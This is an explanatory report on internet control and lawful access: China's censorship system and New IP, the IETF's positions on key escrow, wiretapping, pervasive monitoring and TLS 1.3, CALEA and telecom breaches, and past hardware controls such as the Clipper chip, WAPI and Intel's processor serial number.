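State control of the internet in China begins with licensing. A company needs a state licence to provide internet access, and the state must own at least 51% of any company that runs a backbone, the long-distance lines that connect other networks. Many countries license telephone and internet companies, but China also licenses what travels over the network. Anyone who runs a commercial website or app needs a permit, and news and video require further permits. Officials can fine or close a service that operates without the permits it needs. Because owners know that officials can take their licences away,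 the other rules are much easier to enforce.

The second method is to control connections to other countries. Since 1996, Chinese networks have had to connect to the rest of the world through gateways that the government designates and state-owned companies operate. The law forbids other routes, including unapproved virtual private networks, which carry traffic through an encrypted tunnel. Because there are so few gateways, the state can inspect what passes through them, using the system known as the Great Firewall. Its operators don't publish its methods, so outside researchers have worked them out by sending test traffic. The firewall blocks packets to banned addresses and gives false answers when a computer looks up the address of a banned site. It also searches passing data for forbidden words and web addresses, and when it finds one, it sends both computers a message that ends their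 connection.

The firewall does little about traffic that stays within China, so the government also makes companies responsible for their users. Internet providers and websites must record, report and stop prohibited content, or risk fines and the loss of their licences. The prohibited categories, which include material that harms "national honor" or social stability, are so vague that a cautious company will delete more than the law requires. Regional offices of the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, also look for prohibited posts and order companies to remove them. Since 2018 the police have been able to inspect companies at random to check that they have the required safeguards.

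The last method is real-name registration. Almost any service that lets people post or send messages must first check their legal identity, although they may still use a different name in public. Internet providers must also check their subscribers' identities, and a café must check a customer's identity card before letting the customer online. Providers record which subscriber had which IP address at what time, and a ministry keeps a database of which provider holds which addresses. Police who find an illegal post can look up its IP address in the database and demand the subscriber's name from the provider.

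People evade the system. In 2013 the Chinese press reported on an internet café whose regular customers used forged identity cards with Barack Obama's name and picture. The system is also expensive and depends on thousands of companies doing what the state tells them. New IP would not have solved these problems. The police would still have had to ask the provider for a name, and the shut-off function would have added little to the power they already have over providers.

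New IP would have made it easier to trace customers who share an address, but China can also solve that problem with IPv6, which has enough addresses for every device to have its own. The government set a goal of moving the whole country to IPv6 by 2025. In 2006 the New York Times warned that IPv6 would make Chinese internet users easier to trace, much as critics later warned about New IP.

### Would New IP have helped other governments?

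Mueller and Yoo also doubt that governments without China's system had more to gain from New IP, because its features would have depended on the same laws and institutions. An encrypted subscriber number is useless if providers don't know who their subscribers are. To block articles by their content addresses, a censor would have to force everyone to use such addresses and control traffic across the border. Otherwise people would fetch the articles from abroad in the ordinary way. A government able to do all this could already censor quite well over IP.

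This argument is strongest for countries that have either all of China's system or none of it, but many have only part of it. A government that already registered subscribers but kept poor records of their addresses would have found it easier to trace them if the packets themselves carried that information. Router makers would also have spread the cost of developing the feature across customers everywhere, including those whose governments had never asked for it.

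The argument is also weaker for control across borders, because China's laws bind companies in China and its firewall can only keep foreign material out. Huawei's accountability agent might have let an official in Beijing silence a writer in Berlin, if networks abroad had installed it and let it carry out such orders automatically. That would have required many conditions to hold, but it is the clearest example of a power that New IP might have given a government and that domestic law could not. New IP's defeat kept that power out of an international standard but did not reduce the power that the Chinese government already had.

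### Where the ideas went

Parts of New IP returned to the ITU-T within months. The Internet Society lists March 2021 proposals for work on "polymorphic networking" and "immersive real-time communications", a June discussion of a group on 6G mobile networks, and a September proposal for security guidelines on "deterministic communication services". It counts all of these as elements of New IP but gives only their titles, so it is hard to judge how much of the original design each kept. Some of the resemblance may mean little, because the IETF and other bodies were also working on guaranteed delivery times.

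The House Select Committee on the CCP was more definite in its 2025 letter, calling polymorphic networking and deterministic communications "rebranded elements" of New IP. The committee now saw the proposal as part of a wider pattern. It asked Futurewei about its finances, AI work and dealings with Nvidia, and noted that Futurewei had held the lease on three buildings on Nvidia's Santa Clara campus for a decade. The committee suggested that this might not be a coincidence, but it offered no evidence that Futurewei had taken anything from Nvidia.

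Another Chinese-led proposal came closer to approval at the ITU-T. It would have recorded the ownership of internet names and addresses on a blockchain, a shared ledger that only approved organisations, such as the address registries, could help run. This would have replaced the present system, which ICANN leads. Mueller and Yoo describe the proposal as loosely related to New IP, with Huawei behind both. The draft reached the last stage before approval in late 2021, when British delegates objected and sent it back for another review. Approval would not have forced anyone to use the ledger, but it would have given the idea an official standing that New IP never had.

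Proposals to redesign IP have also come from people with no connection to Huawei. Thain (2026), in *Internet Protocol Version 8 (IPv8)*, proposed that a local server check every outgoing connection against a name lookup and a registry of valid routes. This is one person's draft with no status as a standard, and it was set to expire on 19 October 2026.

The part of New IP with the best prospects is its check on forged source addresses, which engineers are now developing at the IETF. In 2022 the IETF set up a working group on such checks within and between networks. Mueller and Yoo found Chinese participants heavily involved in the group, and they expect its work to provide much of what Huawei called intrinsic security without a new internet protocol. Checking that an address is genuine does not in itself put a subscriber's identity in the packet or let another network cut the sender off. A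 government that wants the name behind a genuine address must still get it from the provider, and how easily it can do so depends on the law of the provider's country.

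## What happened when governments wanted access built into internet protocols?

The IETF did not mention surveillance in its reply to New IP, but its engineers had been arguing about it since the 1990s. At that time, governments wanted to restrict encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Later, some engineers asked whether internet telephone standards should include wiretaps. The IETF declined to help, but governments could still get wiretaps from the companies that run the networks.

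### Copies of the keys

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption. It also promoted key escrow, in which third parties hold copies of users' keys so that the state can obtain them, and tried to build this into a telephone encryption device, the Clipper chip. Two committees that oversee the internet's architecture and standards, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), responded with a joint statement, RFC 1984 (IAB and IESG, 1996), which opposed export controls, limits on key length, compulsory escrow and bans on encryption.

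They argued that a modern cipher is only as safe as its keys, so a secret key should never leave its user's control. Escrow requires users to hand over a copy, and a store of copies is a new target for thieves. Escrowing the keys that people use to sign documents would be even worse, because whoever held the copies could impersonate the owners, and a defendant could claim that the government had forged the evidence. A company working in two rival countries would also have a problem, since neither government would want the other to have the company's keys.

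The IAB and IESG also doubted that escrow would catch serious criminals. A criminal could encrypt a message with a private system before encrypting it with the escrowed one, so police who removed the escrowed layer would still face the private one. They also argued that export controls could not keep encryption scarce, because "any hobbyist can program a PC to do powerful encryption". These arguments are good for careful criminals but weaker for careless ones, who use whatever their equipment offers. The statement gave no figures for its claim that such policies would bring police only a "marginal or illusory benefit".

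In 2015, when compulsory escrow was under discussion again, the IESG made RFC 1984 a Best Current Practice, the IETF's label for its agreed policies. Its *Document Action* announcing the change said the RFC's principles had held up well for nearly two decades.

### The wiretapping debate

Makers of telephone equipment had long built in wiretapping functions, often because the law required it. In 1999 IETF engineers were writing standards for telephone calls over the internet, and some members of one working group asked whether to add such functions. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, opened the question to everyone through a new mailing list called Raven. The list's opening message, in the IETF archives, included the best argument for taking part, which was that if somebody had to design these functions, the IETF might make them more secure and ensure that they left a reliable audit trail.

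Nearly 500 people joined the list, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Some thought governments had no right to wiretap, while others thought someone would build wiretapping functions anyway, so the technology's inventors should do it. Few spoke strongly in favour of adding the functions and many spoke against, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands.

RFC 2804, the IAB and IESG's *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000), announced that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. It defined wiretapping as delivering a communication to a third party who has deliberately targeted it, without the sender or recipients knowing, when the sender expects privacy. The definition applied whether or not a court had approved the wiretap.

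The IETF refused partly because wiretap laws vary from country to country while its standards apply everywhere, so national bodies were better placed to do the work. It also refused because operators could already copy unencrypted traffic with ordinary diagnostic functions. The IAB and IESG knew of no engineering solution that would give a third party access to a conversation if the two ends encrypted it properly.

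The most general reason the IAB and IESG gave was security. A wiretap has to work without alerting its target, so the designer must include a hidden way to disclose information. In an encrypted conference call, for example, the system would have to keep participants from knowing everyone who received the keys. It could then promise privacy only as long as nobody used the wiretap function. The extra complexity would also make accidental flaws more likely, so the IAB and IESG concluded that a wiretap function lowers security even when nobody is using it.

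The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was morally wrong, because its participants disagreed and a protocol cannot detect "on the wire" whether an act is moral. It did observe that people tend to use effective tools for purposes the designers never intended, including illegal ones. Engineers could therefore support the same policy whether or not they trusted the police, though the effect on police was the same as if the IETF had refused on moral grounds.

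The policy also asked anyone who did build a wiretapping mechanism to publish it, so that others could look for flaws.

### Mass surveillance as an attack

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency and its partners were collecting. Robachevsky (2014), in *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack*, links the IETF's next statement to the surveillance revealed over the previous year.

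The wiretapping policy barely addressed this kind of spying, because its definition covered only targeted interception and expressly excluded random monitoring of a large population. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) later defined pervasive monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance that collects content or metadata, such as packet headers. It called such monitoring an attack because it subverts the intentions of the people communicating without their agreement.

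The IETF used "attack" in a technical sense that implied nothing about motive. An intelligence agency, an advertising company and a criminal gang can all use the same techniques, and a protocol cannot block the gang without also blocking the agency. So the IETF would design against all of them. In 2000 it had declined to build a feature for governments. It now went further and committed to making some of their existing surveillance harder.

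The new duty on engineers was fairly light. Anyone writing an IETF standard had to be able to explain, if asked, how they had considered pervasive monitoring. Farrell and Tschofenig expected to make such monitoring more expensive or easier to detect, not to prevent it altogether. They accepted that operators need some monitoring to manage their networks and filter spam, and that making networks "unmanageable" was unacceptable. They left the balance between hindering pervasive monitoring and keeping networks manageable to be settled case by case.

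### The banks and TLS 1.3

While the IETF was writing version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, it received a request for access. The request came from banks rather than a government, though they made it partly because the law required them to monitor their staff.

In earlier versions of TLS, a browser could choose a secret, encrypt it with the server's long-term public key and send it to the server. Anyone with a copy of the server's private key could recover the secret and read the traffic, even from a recording made months before. Banks put copies of the private key on their own monitoring machines to read traffic this way. TLS 1.3 dropped this method and relied mainly on ephemeral Diffie-Hellman instead.

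In the simplest form of the key exchange, the browser and server use a public number g and a large public prime p. The browser picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side then combines its own secret with the other's message to get g^(ab) mod p, from which both derive their encryption keys. An eavesdropper who has only the two messages has no practical way to compute that number. The two computers pick a new a and b for each connection and then discard them, so a thief who later steals the server's long-term key cannot decrypt recordings of past connections. This property, called forward secrecy, also kept the banks' monitoring machines from decrypting traffic.

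In September 2016 Kennedy, of the financial industry group BITS, asked the TLS working group to delay the standard until it had a solution for companies that needed to decrypt their internal traffic. He wrote on behalf of about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, which decrypted this traffic to find malware, investigate fraud and trace faults. They also had to keep readable copies of certain employees' communications for investigators. He argued that monitoring software on each employee's computer would not be adequate, because the employee had the computer and could tamper with it. In 1984, Saltzer and colleagues had made an exception to the end-to-end argument for much the same situation, in which controls guard against the user.

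Kenny (2016), a member of the mailing list, answered "no" because the aim was a more secure internet. He added that the group was on its fifteenth draft and had removed the old method about a dozen drafts earlier.

The banks' request had more support than that reply suggests. In July 2017 the working group discussed letting data-centre servers reuse one Diffie-Hellman secret. The chairs asked people to hum for or against working on the problem, which is how the IETF gauges opinion. Russ Housley (2017) reported that the room was evenly split. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) then proposed a version that both ends of a connection would have to accept.

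The minutes of the March 2018 meeting (IETF, 2018) record several objections to the proposal. It had not received the formal security analysis that TLS 1.3 had. A browser that opted in could not tell who else would get the keys, and one speaker warned that states might compel operators to share them. Another asked why the protocol had to change if the owner of a data centre could arrange access separately. The group found no consensus to adopt the proposal. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2018), BITS said the IETF would be providing "privacy for crooks".

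The European standards body ETSI provided the monitoring access that the IETF would not. In November 2018 ETSI (2018) announced "eTLS", for "enterprise TLS", which it said was created "by industry, for industry". In this variant the server keeps the same secret b for many connections. A monitoring machine with a copy of b can take the client's g^a from the recorded traffic and compute the keys. Unmodified TLS 1.3 browsers can connect to such a server.

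The IETF's security directors complained to ETSI the following month. They said that a fixed key violated the assumptions behind TLS 1.3, making the variant a different protocol, and that ETSI had said it did not plan to use the name TLS (IETF, 2018). ETSI changed the name to Enterprise Transport Security but kept the fixed key. ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019) restricts its use to the inside of an organisation's network. It also requires the server's certificate to disclose that others may hold the key, although an optional annex lets operators omit this if they have informed users in another way. The disclosure may not help much, because ETSI did not specify what a browser should do with it.

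The objector who had asked why the protocol needed to change turned out to have a good point. The US standards institute NIST worked with technology companies to build several monitoring systems for data centres that use TLS 1.3. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025), which Housley co-wrote, describes these systems as compliant with the standard. NIST said in *Now Available*, its announcement of the final guide, that the project had demonstrated that companies could get the visibility they needed. These were demonstrations, so they don't settle the banks' complaint about cost, but they show that a server's owner can read its traffic without the IETF weakening the protocol for everyone else.

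### What Congress required of carriers

By the time of these debates, the United States already required telephone carriers to build wiretapping into their networks. Under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, carriers must be able to isolate a customer's communications and deliver them to the authorities under a court order. Police had once attached taps to suspects' copper lines, but digital exchanges, call forwarding and mobile phones were making that harder. The FBI told Congress that carriers could not always carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

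This is still the core of law enforcement's case for lawful access. A legislature has decided that police may listen in on some suspects, and a judge has approved the particular tap. If the equipment can't carry out the tap, an engineer's choice that no voter approved protects the suspect. James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued in 2014 that investigators had the legal authority to intercept communications but increasingly lacked the technical ability. Some evidence, such as a conversation planning a crime, may also be impossible to get afterwards.

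The engineers reply that equipment can check only whether someone has the right credentials, which a thief may have, and not whether a warrant is genuine or deserved. Manufacturers also sell the same equipment in countries where judges are less independent. A society could still accept the police argument and decide that the evidence is worth the risk, but that risk falls on every customer of the network, including those whom no court would ever allow the police to tap.

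CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt a message that its customer has encrypted unless the carrier provided the encryption and has the means to decrypt it. The law also largely exempted internet services at first, but in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, extended it to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. A federal appeals court upheld the extension the next year.

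Manufacturers were preparing for such rules before the FCC acted. *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004), published as RFC 3924, described the network equipment maker's design. Fred Baker had chaired the IETF when it adopted the wiretapping policy. Publishing the design was consistent with that policy, which had asked for this kind of openness, but the IESG attached a note stating that the IETF had not reviewed the design's security and disclaimed any knowledge of its fitness.

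In Cisco's design, an agency delivers a court order to the provider, whose authorised staff enter the target and the duration of the tap into a separate machine. That machine instructs a router on the normal path of the target's traffic to copy the relevant packets, then passes the copies to the agency in the format that national law requires. The agency does not control the router directly. Encrypted links, audit logs and automatic expiry are meant to prevent misuse. The target must not be able to detect the tap. If the target has encrypted the traffic with keys the provider does not have, the agency can't read the packets it receives.

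In November 2005, network operators discussed a legal challenge to the new internet wiretapping rules. One participant recommended the IETF's policy against building wiretapping into its standards. Baker (2005), in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, then referred the group to Cisco's wiretapping design.

### Athens

By then, unknown intruders had already misused a wiretapping function in Greece, as *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes. Around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, they began using the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, senior ministers and the mayor of Athens. The tapping ended in March 2005, after Ericsson, which made the exchanges, found the intruders' software while investigating a fault with text messages.

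Vodafone had not been running wiretaps for the police on this system. The wiretap functions came with Ericsson's software, but Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing and recording authorised taps, so it had no log that would have exposed the unauthorised ones. The functions were designed to be invisible to the people being tapped, and they were also invisible to Vodafone, which owned the exchanges. The case supports the 2000 warning that a wiretap function creates a risk even when nobody is using it legitimately, though a defender of lawful access could fairly conclude that the management program should be compulsory.

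### Salt Typhoon

A far larger intrusion became public in September 2024. The FCC (2025) says that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, infiltrated at least eight US communications companies. Chinese officials have denied the allegations. Press reports soon claimed that the hackers had entered the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

The official confirmation is narrower. In a joint statement on 13 November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders. The hackers therefore took data connected with lawful surveillance, but the agencies did not say that the intruders had operated the wiretap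 systems or set up taps of their own. A later account by ASIS, an association of security professionals, does list the systems used for court-ordered tracking among the things the hackers obtained.

Either way, a spy agency could use such data to find out which of its agents the FBI was watching. But call records and private conversations are also at risk at a carrier with no wiretap system, so CALEA doesn't explain the whole campaign, and poor general security played a large part. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government was warned in 2022 that weaknesses in national telecoms networks had created a "perilous" situation. The warning was in a report by the government's own cyber agency, which had withheld it from the public, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

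The known extent of the hacking has grown since. The FBI warned in August 2025 that the campaign had reached 80 countries, according to a Washington Post report cited in an FCC document. In August 2026, *Stranger Pings* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had extensive footholds in American networks, although regulators had denied or revoked their licences. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That is a reason for suspicion, but traffic can cross a network without its owner taking part in an attack.

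Surveillance records are also vulnerable after they leave the carrier. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its networks. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) describes the breached networks as ones the bureau uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reports that the breach probably revealed whom the FBI was monitoring. The Hill's *FBI labels data breach 'major incident,' notifies Congress* (2026) reports that the FBI has confirmed on the record that the intruders got in through a third party and that it rates the breach a "major incident".

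US regulators disagree on whether CALEA itself requires carriers to protect their networks. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that it did and proposed new cybersecurity rules. Industry associations objected, and on 20 November 2025 the commission, under new leadership, withdrew both. The FCC now says the ruling misread the law and the proposed rules would have been ineffective, and it prefers to work with carriers directly. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) objected that Salt Typhoon had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses. Carriers must still be able to wiretap their customers, but the requirements for securing that ability are weaker than under the January ruling.

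### How far a refusal reaches

The IETF could decide what went into its own standards. Because it kept wiretapping out of them, a country without a wiretap law did not get that function along with the protocol, and anyone who wanted it had to design, pay for and defend it themselves. The IETF could also protect the name TLS, but only by persuading ETSI. Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledged that the legal and political side of surveillance is outside the IETF's scope.

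The IETF therefore could not stop Congress from giving orders to carriers, Cisco from selling them the equipment to comply, or networks from blocking TLS 1.3. ETSI warned that organisations unable to inspect TLS 1.3 traffic might block it at their gateways, forcing users back to older, less secure versions. A government that controlled a country's gateways could do the same.

The IETF had more influence over what a wiretap could collect. When a connection uses TLS 1.3, police can't get its contents from a tap at the carrier. They have to go to one of the ends, for example by seizing the suspect's phone or serving an order on the company that runs the server.

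## What became of earlier controls built into hardware?

In 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which was meant to build government access into callers' own equipment so that encrypted phone calls could still be wiretapped. Over the next three decades, the Chinese government and two American chipmakers also built controls into hardware that other people would own. Most of these controls failed, for different reasons.

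### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T began making the TSD-3600, a device that plugged in between a phone's handset and base and encrypted calls at the press of a button. Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) recounts that federal police had worried for years about criminals and terrorists encrypting their calls, and that this was a device such people could afford. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced an alternative. The National Security Agency (NSA) had developed a chip with strong encryption that the government could unlock when it had legal authority to listen. AT&T agreed to put the chip in its device, and the government agreed to buy a large number of them.

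*Key Escrowing Today*, a 1994 paper by Denning and Smid, describes the system in detail. They were hardly neutral, since Smid managed the programme and Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the technology for the government. Every chip had an identification number and its own 80-bit secret key. When technicians programmed a chip, their equipment split its key into two components that would give the key when combined by exclusive-or, an operation that gives a 1 where two strings of bits differ and a 0 where they match. For example, the components 0110 and 1100 give the key 1010. Anyone who has only one component learns nothing about the key, because the other could be any string. One component went to the standards institute NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury, and these two escrow agencies kept them in encrypted form on floppy disks.

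At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a fresh session key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit "law enforcement access field", which had this structure:

field = E_F( E_D(S) ‖ ID ‖ A )

Here S is the session key, D is the chip's own key, ID is the chip's identification number and A is a 16-bit check value for detecting tampering. F is a "family key" that all the chips shared. E_F and E_D mean encryption with F and D, and ‖ means that one piece of data follows another.

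An investigator with a lawful wiretap would feed the intercepted call into a decryption machine, which used F to remove the outer layer and read the chip's ID. The investigator sent the ID to both escrow agencies and certified the legal authority for the tap. Officers from each agency then brought a disk with their component and loaded it into the machine. The machine combined the two components into D, used D to recover S, and decrypted the call with S. Both callers' devices used the same session key, so D for one chip was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation. The investigator had to erase D when the authorised surveillance ended.

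This arrangement gave some protection against a single corrupt official but less against the government as a whole, since both escrow agencies belonged to the executive branch. The public also had to take the encryption on trust. The NSA classified the algorithm to prevent its use in products without the escrow function, and this kept most independent experts from examining it. The government let a few outside cryptographers, including Denning, review it, and they found no significant risk of a hidden weakness.

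When NIST (1994) adopted Clipper as a federal standard, it published a summary of the comments it had received. The critics included 213 individuals, 19 industry organisations and seven federal bodies, all concerned that the government had proposed the standard without announcing the details of the escrow system. NIST replied to some objections by pointing out that the public did not have to use Clipper and that the administration would not propose laws to limit other encryption.

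That concession made the scheme more acceptable but much less useful. Denning and Smid accepted that people determined to avoid government access could encrypt their messages some other way, and RFC 1984 later made the same objection to escrow in general. Clipper could therefore catch only people who used it because it was convenient or common. It first had to become common, which the government tried to encourage by letting manufacturers export escrowed products to most buyers after an initial review, while it still restricted exports of other strong encryption.

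In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published a flaw he had found in a prototype encryption card with a more advanced version of the chip. He showed that a user could defeat the access function and still encrypt messages. Denning and Smid answered that the attack was impractical during a phone call and that the finished cards would have countermeasures. They may have been right about AT&T's device, but the flaw was embarrassing because the whole purpose of the scheme was access.

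Sales were poor in any case. An FBI paper on the website of the privacy group EPIC (1993) set out a plan for the government to buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices, with either Clipper or an older cipher, for about $1,000 each, roughly half what the FBI was paying for other secure phones. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government turned out to be the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Clipper was defunct by 1996, but Nvidia cited it in 2025 as an argument against controls on AI chips.

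### China's own version of Wi-Fi security

The Chinese government tried compulsion instead. Early Wi-Fi was insecure because its original encryption used a weak 40-bit key that everyone on a network shared. In 2001, China's information industry ministry set up a group to write a replacement, according to Gao (2008) in *WAPI*, a case study based partly on interviews with Chinese officials and companies. The group produced WAPI, short for WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure, where WLAN means a wireless local network.

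In November 2003 two Chinese agencies decreed that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless network equipment in China unless it complied with WAPI. The government treated WAPI's encryption algorithm as a state secret and licensed it only to selected Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Gao counts 11 of them, while *Breaking Down Trade Barriers* (Updegrove, 2004) gives 24. Foreign manufacturers had to reach an agreement with one of these companies, many of which were their competitors, and feared that their partners would charge too much or learn their designs.

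The agencies soon gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004 to comply, and the opponents used the time to organise. The engineering association IEEE, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, warned that WAPI would split the world market, and offered to include it in its next security standard, 802.11i. In March, the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice-premiers. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation by an American industry lobbyist, includes an extract from the letter. In it, the officials objected that no other government required consumer devices to use one particular kind of encryption. They also thought that forcing foreign suppliers to transfer technology broke China's commitments to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In April, Intel announced that it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI.

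At a meeting of a US–China trade commission on 21 April, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to relax some controls on high-technology exports and support China's bid for "market economy status" at the WTO.

American pressure clearly mattered, but China also had a practical reason to give way. Gao reports that only one Chinese computer maker, Founder, had obtained certification for its WAPI products. Two ministry officials told him that Founder's access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi and cost too much to produce. If the ban had taken effect in June, Chinese buyers would have had almost no wireless equipment to choose from.

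China then sought international approval through ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Three of the five Chinese experts due to attend a meeting in Florida in November 2004 could not get US visas, and a Chinese delegation walked out of the next meeting, in Frankfurt, because the organisers had taken WAPI off the agenda. In the final ballot, in March 2006, eight of the 30 countries that voted on WAPI supported it, while 24 of 31 supported IEEE's 802.11i.

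Some ISO members said they voted against WAPI partly because its algorithm was secret and they could not rule out a backdoor, though they did not claim to have found one. Others worried that WAPI was incompatible with 802.11i and earlier versions of Wi-Fi. China appealed, accusing IEEE of intimidation and conspiracy, and some ISO members agreed that IEEE had lobbied them intensely. But IEEE also had more than 200 million devices already in use, and a country had little reason to vote for a standard that would not work with them.

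### How WAPI came back

WAPI returned through mobile phones. China had never approved a phone that could connect to a wireless local network, so manufacturers had to disable that function to sell phones there. China Daily (2010) reported that China Unicom sold its first iPhones with Wi-Fi turned off. In 2009 the industry ministry created an approval process for phones with Wi-Fi, and its officials told American diplomats that a phone would pass only if it also supported WAPI. The US government complained about this in the WTO's *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009). It noted that Chinese officials had said there was no written or published rule, so China had not notified the WTO of one.

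This time China got further. USTR (2016), the US trade representative's report to Congress, says China "eventually moved forward" with plans to require WAPI in phones despite American objections. Chinese engineers have since written guidance on using WAPI with 802.11be, the 2024 version of Wi-Fi.

The new requirement was much easier to meet than the old one. A manufacturer could add WAPI and keep ordinary Wi-Fi, so the same phone worked everywhere. China had also indicated in 2006 that it would license foreign companies directly. An engineer at Motorola's Chinese business told China Daily that adding the standard was cheap and needed only a software update, and that Chinese consumers were the ones who had suffered when phones came without Wi-Fi. Manufacturers also had a strong reason to comply, since they could not otherwise sell Wi-Fi phones legally in a huge market. The ministry, however,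 had settled for a weaker rule that required phones to support WAPI but let people go on using ordinary Wi-Fi.

### Intel's serial number

Intel acted without government backing when it announced in January 1999 that every Pentium III processor would have a unique serial number. Intel made about 85% of the world's computer processors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Intel retreats on IDs for chips*, so most new computers might have had such a number within a few years. Intel said in a March 1999 question-and-answer sheet, published by The Register (2000), that companies could use the number to track their machines and that shoppers could combine it with a password for "added confidence" online.

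The number was 96 bits long, and any program on the computer could read it. Intel planned to provide software to turn the function off, but the function would come back on whenever the computer restarted. On 25 January EPIC and two other privacy groups announced a boycott, with a parody of Intel's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". They argued that websites could use the number to follow people without their knowledge. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) quotes one organiser, Jason Catlett of the lobby group Junkbusters, who called it "toxic to privacy".

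Intel changed course within hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking* reports that the company promised to turn the function off by default and to offer owners of existing chips software to keep it off. The chips stayed the same, and EPIC thought the changes inadequate because a website could still refuse entry to anyone who kept the number off. A default setting protects people only if they are free to leave it alone.

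The number was also weaker evidence of identity than Intel's advertising implied. Modern chips use a secret key to sign what they report in attestation, but this chip did not sign its number. A shop's website had to rely on software on the customer's own computer to send the correct number, and a fraudster could alter that software.

McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, reported that Intel had left the ID number out of its next processor. An unnamed Intel source told him that the security benefits "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". Marketing, privacy and engineering staff had all argued against including it. Banks would have liked some of the related security functions that Intel also dropped, but Intel decided on commercial grounds and had little to lose by giving up the number.

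### Nvidia's limit on mining

In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast a new graphics card, the RTX 3060, could mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that rewarded computers for winning a guessing contest. Gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them for mining. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced for Nvidia that the card would mine at about half its natural hash rate, the number of guesses it could make per second. The card's driver, the software through which a computer uses it, would slow the card down when it detected signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm, while other work would run at full speed.

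Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers. It also launched a separate line for professional miners, which let it sell a different product to each group. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that the company promised not to slow cards people already owned. Owners of older cards had no reason to complain, but miners could keep using those cards at full speed.

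In March, Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that Nvidia itself had released a driver without the mining limit, less than a month after the RTX 3060 went on sale. Nvidia extended the limit to other cards in the same series, but miners found ways around much of it over the following months, and some called the limit pointless.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum stopped using proof of work, so it could no longer be mined on graphics cards. Soon afterwards, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* reported that Nvidia's latest drivers no longer limited mining speed. PC Gamer also tested the new drivers for *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, after users reported that their cards were mining at full speed again.

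It is hard to tell how many more cards reached gamers because of the limit. Miners could partly avoid it, but it may still have made the cards less attractive to them, especially at first, when each week of slower mining cost them money. Nvidia needed the limit for only about nineteen months, because mining demand then disappeared.

### A serial number that lasted

Failures like these are easy to find because they made the news. Controls that work without annoying anyone get little coverage, so a list of famous cases will make hardware controls look less likely to work than they are.

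Intel's server processors contain a less famous unique number, the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), which is much like the one that caused the boycott in 1999. Phoronix's *Convenient Intel PPIN Reporting To Come With Linux 5.18* explains that Intel sets the number during manufacture and can trace it to a factory and production run. If a chip in a large data centre starts making errors, the number helps administrators find the chip and helps Intel find others from the same batch. Intel's rival AMD has adopted the idea too. According to Lenovo Press' *Enabling Protected Processor Identification Number (PPIN)*, the number is available on all of Lenovo's ThinkSystem servers with Intel's Xeon Scalable processors or AMD's EPYC processors.

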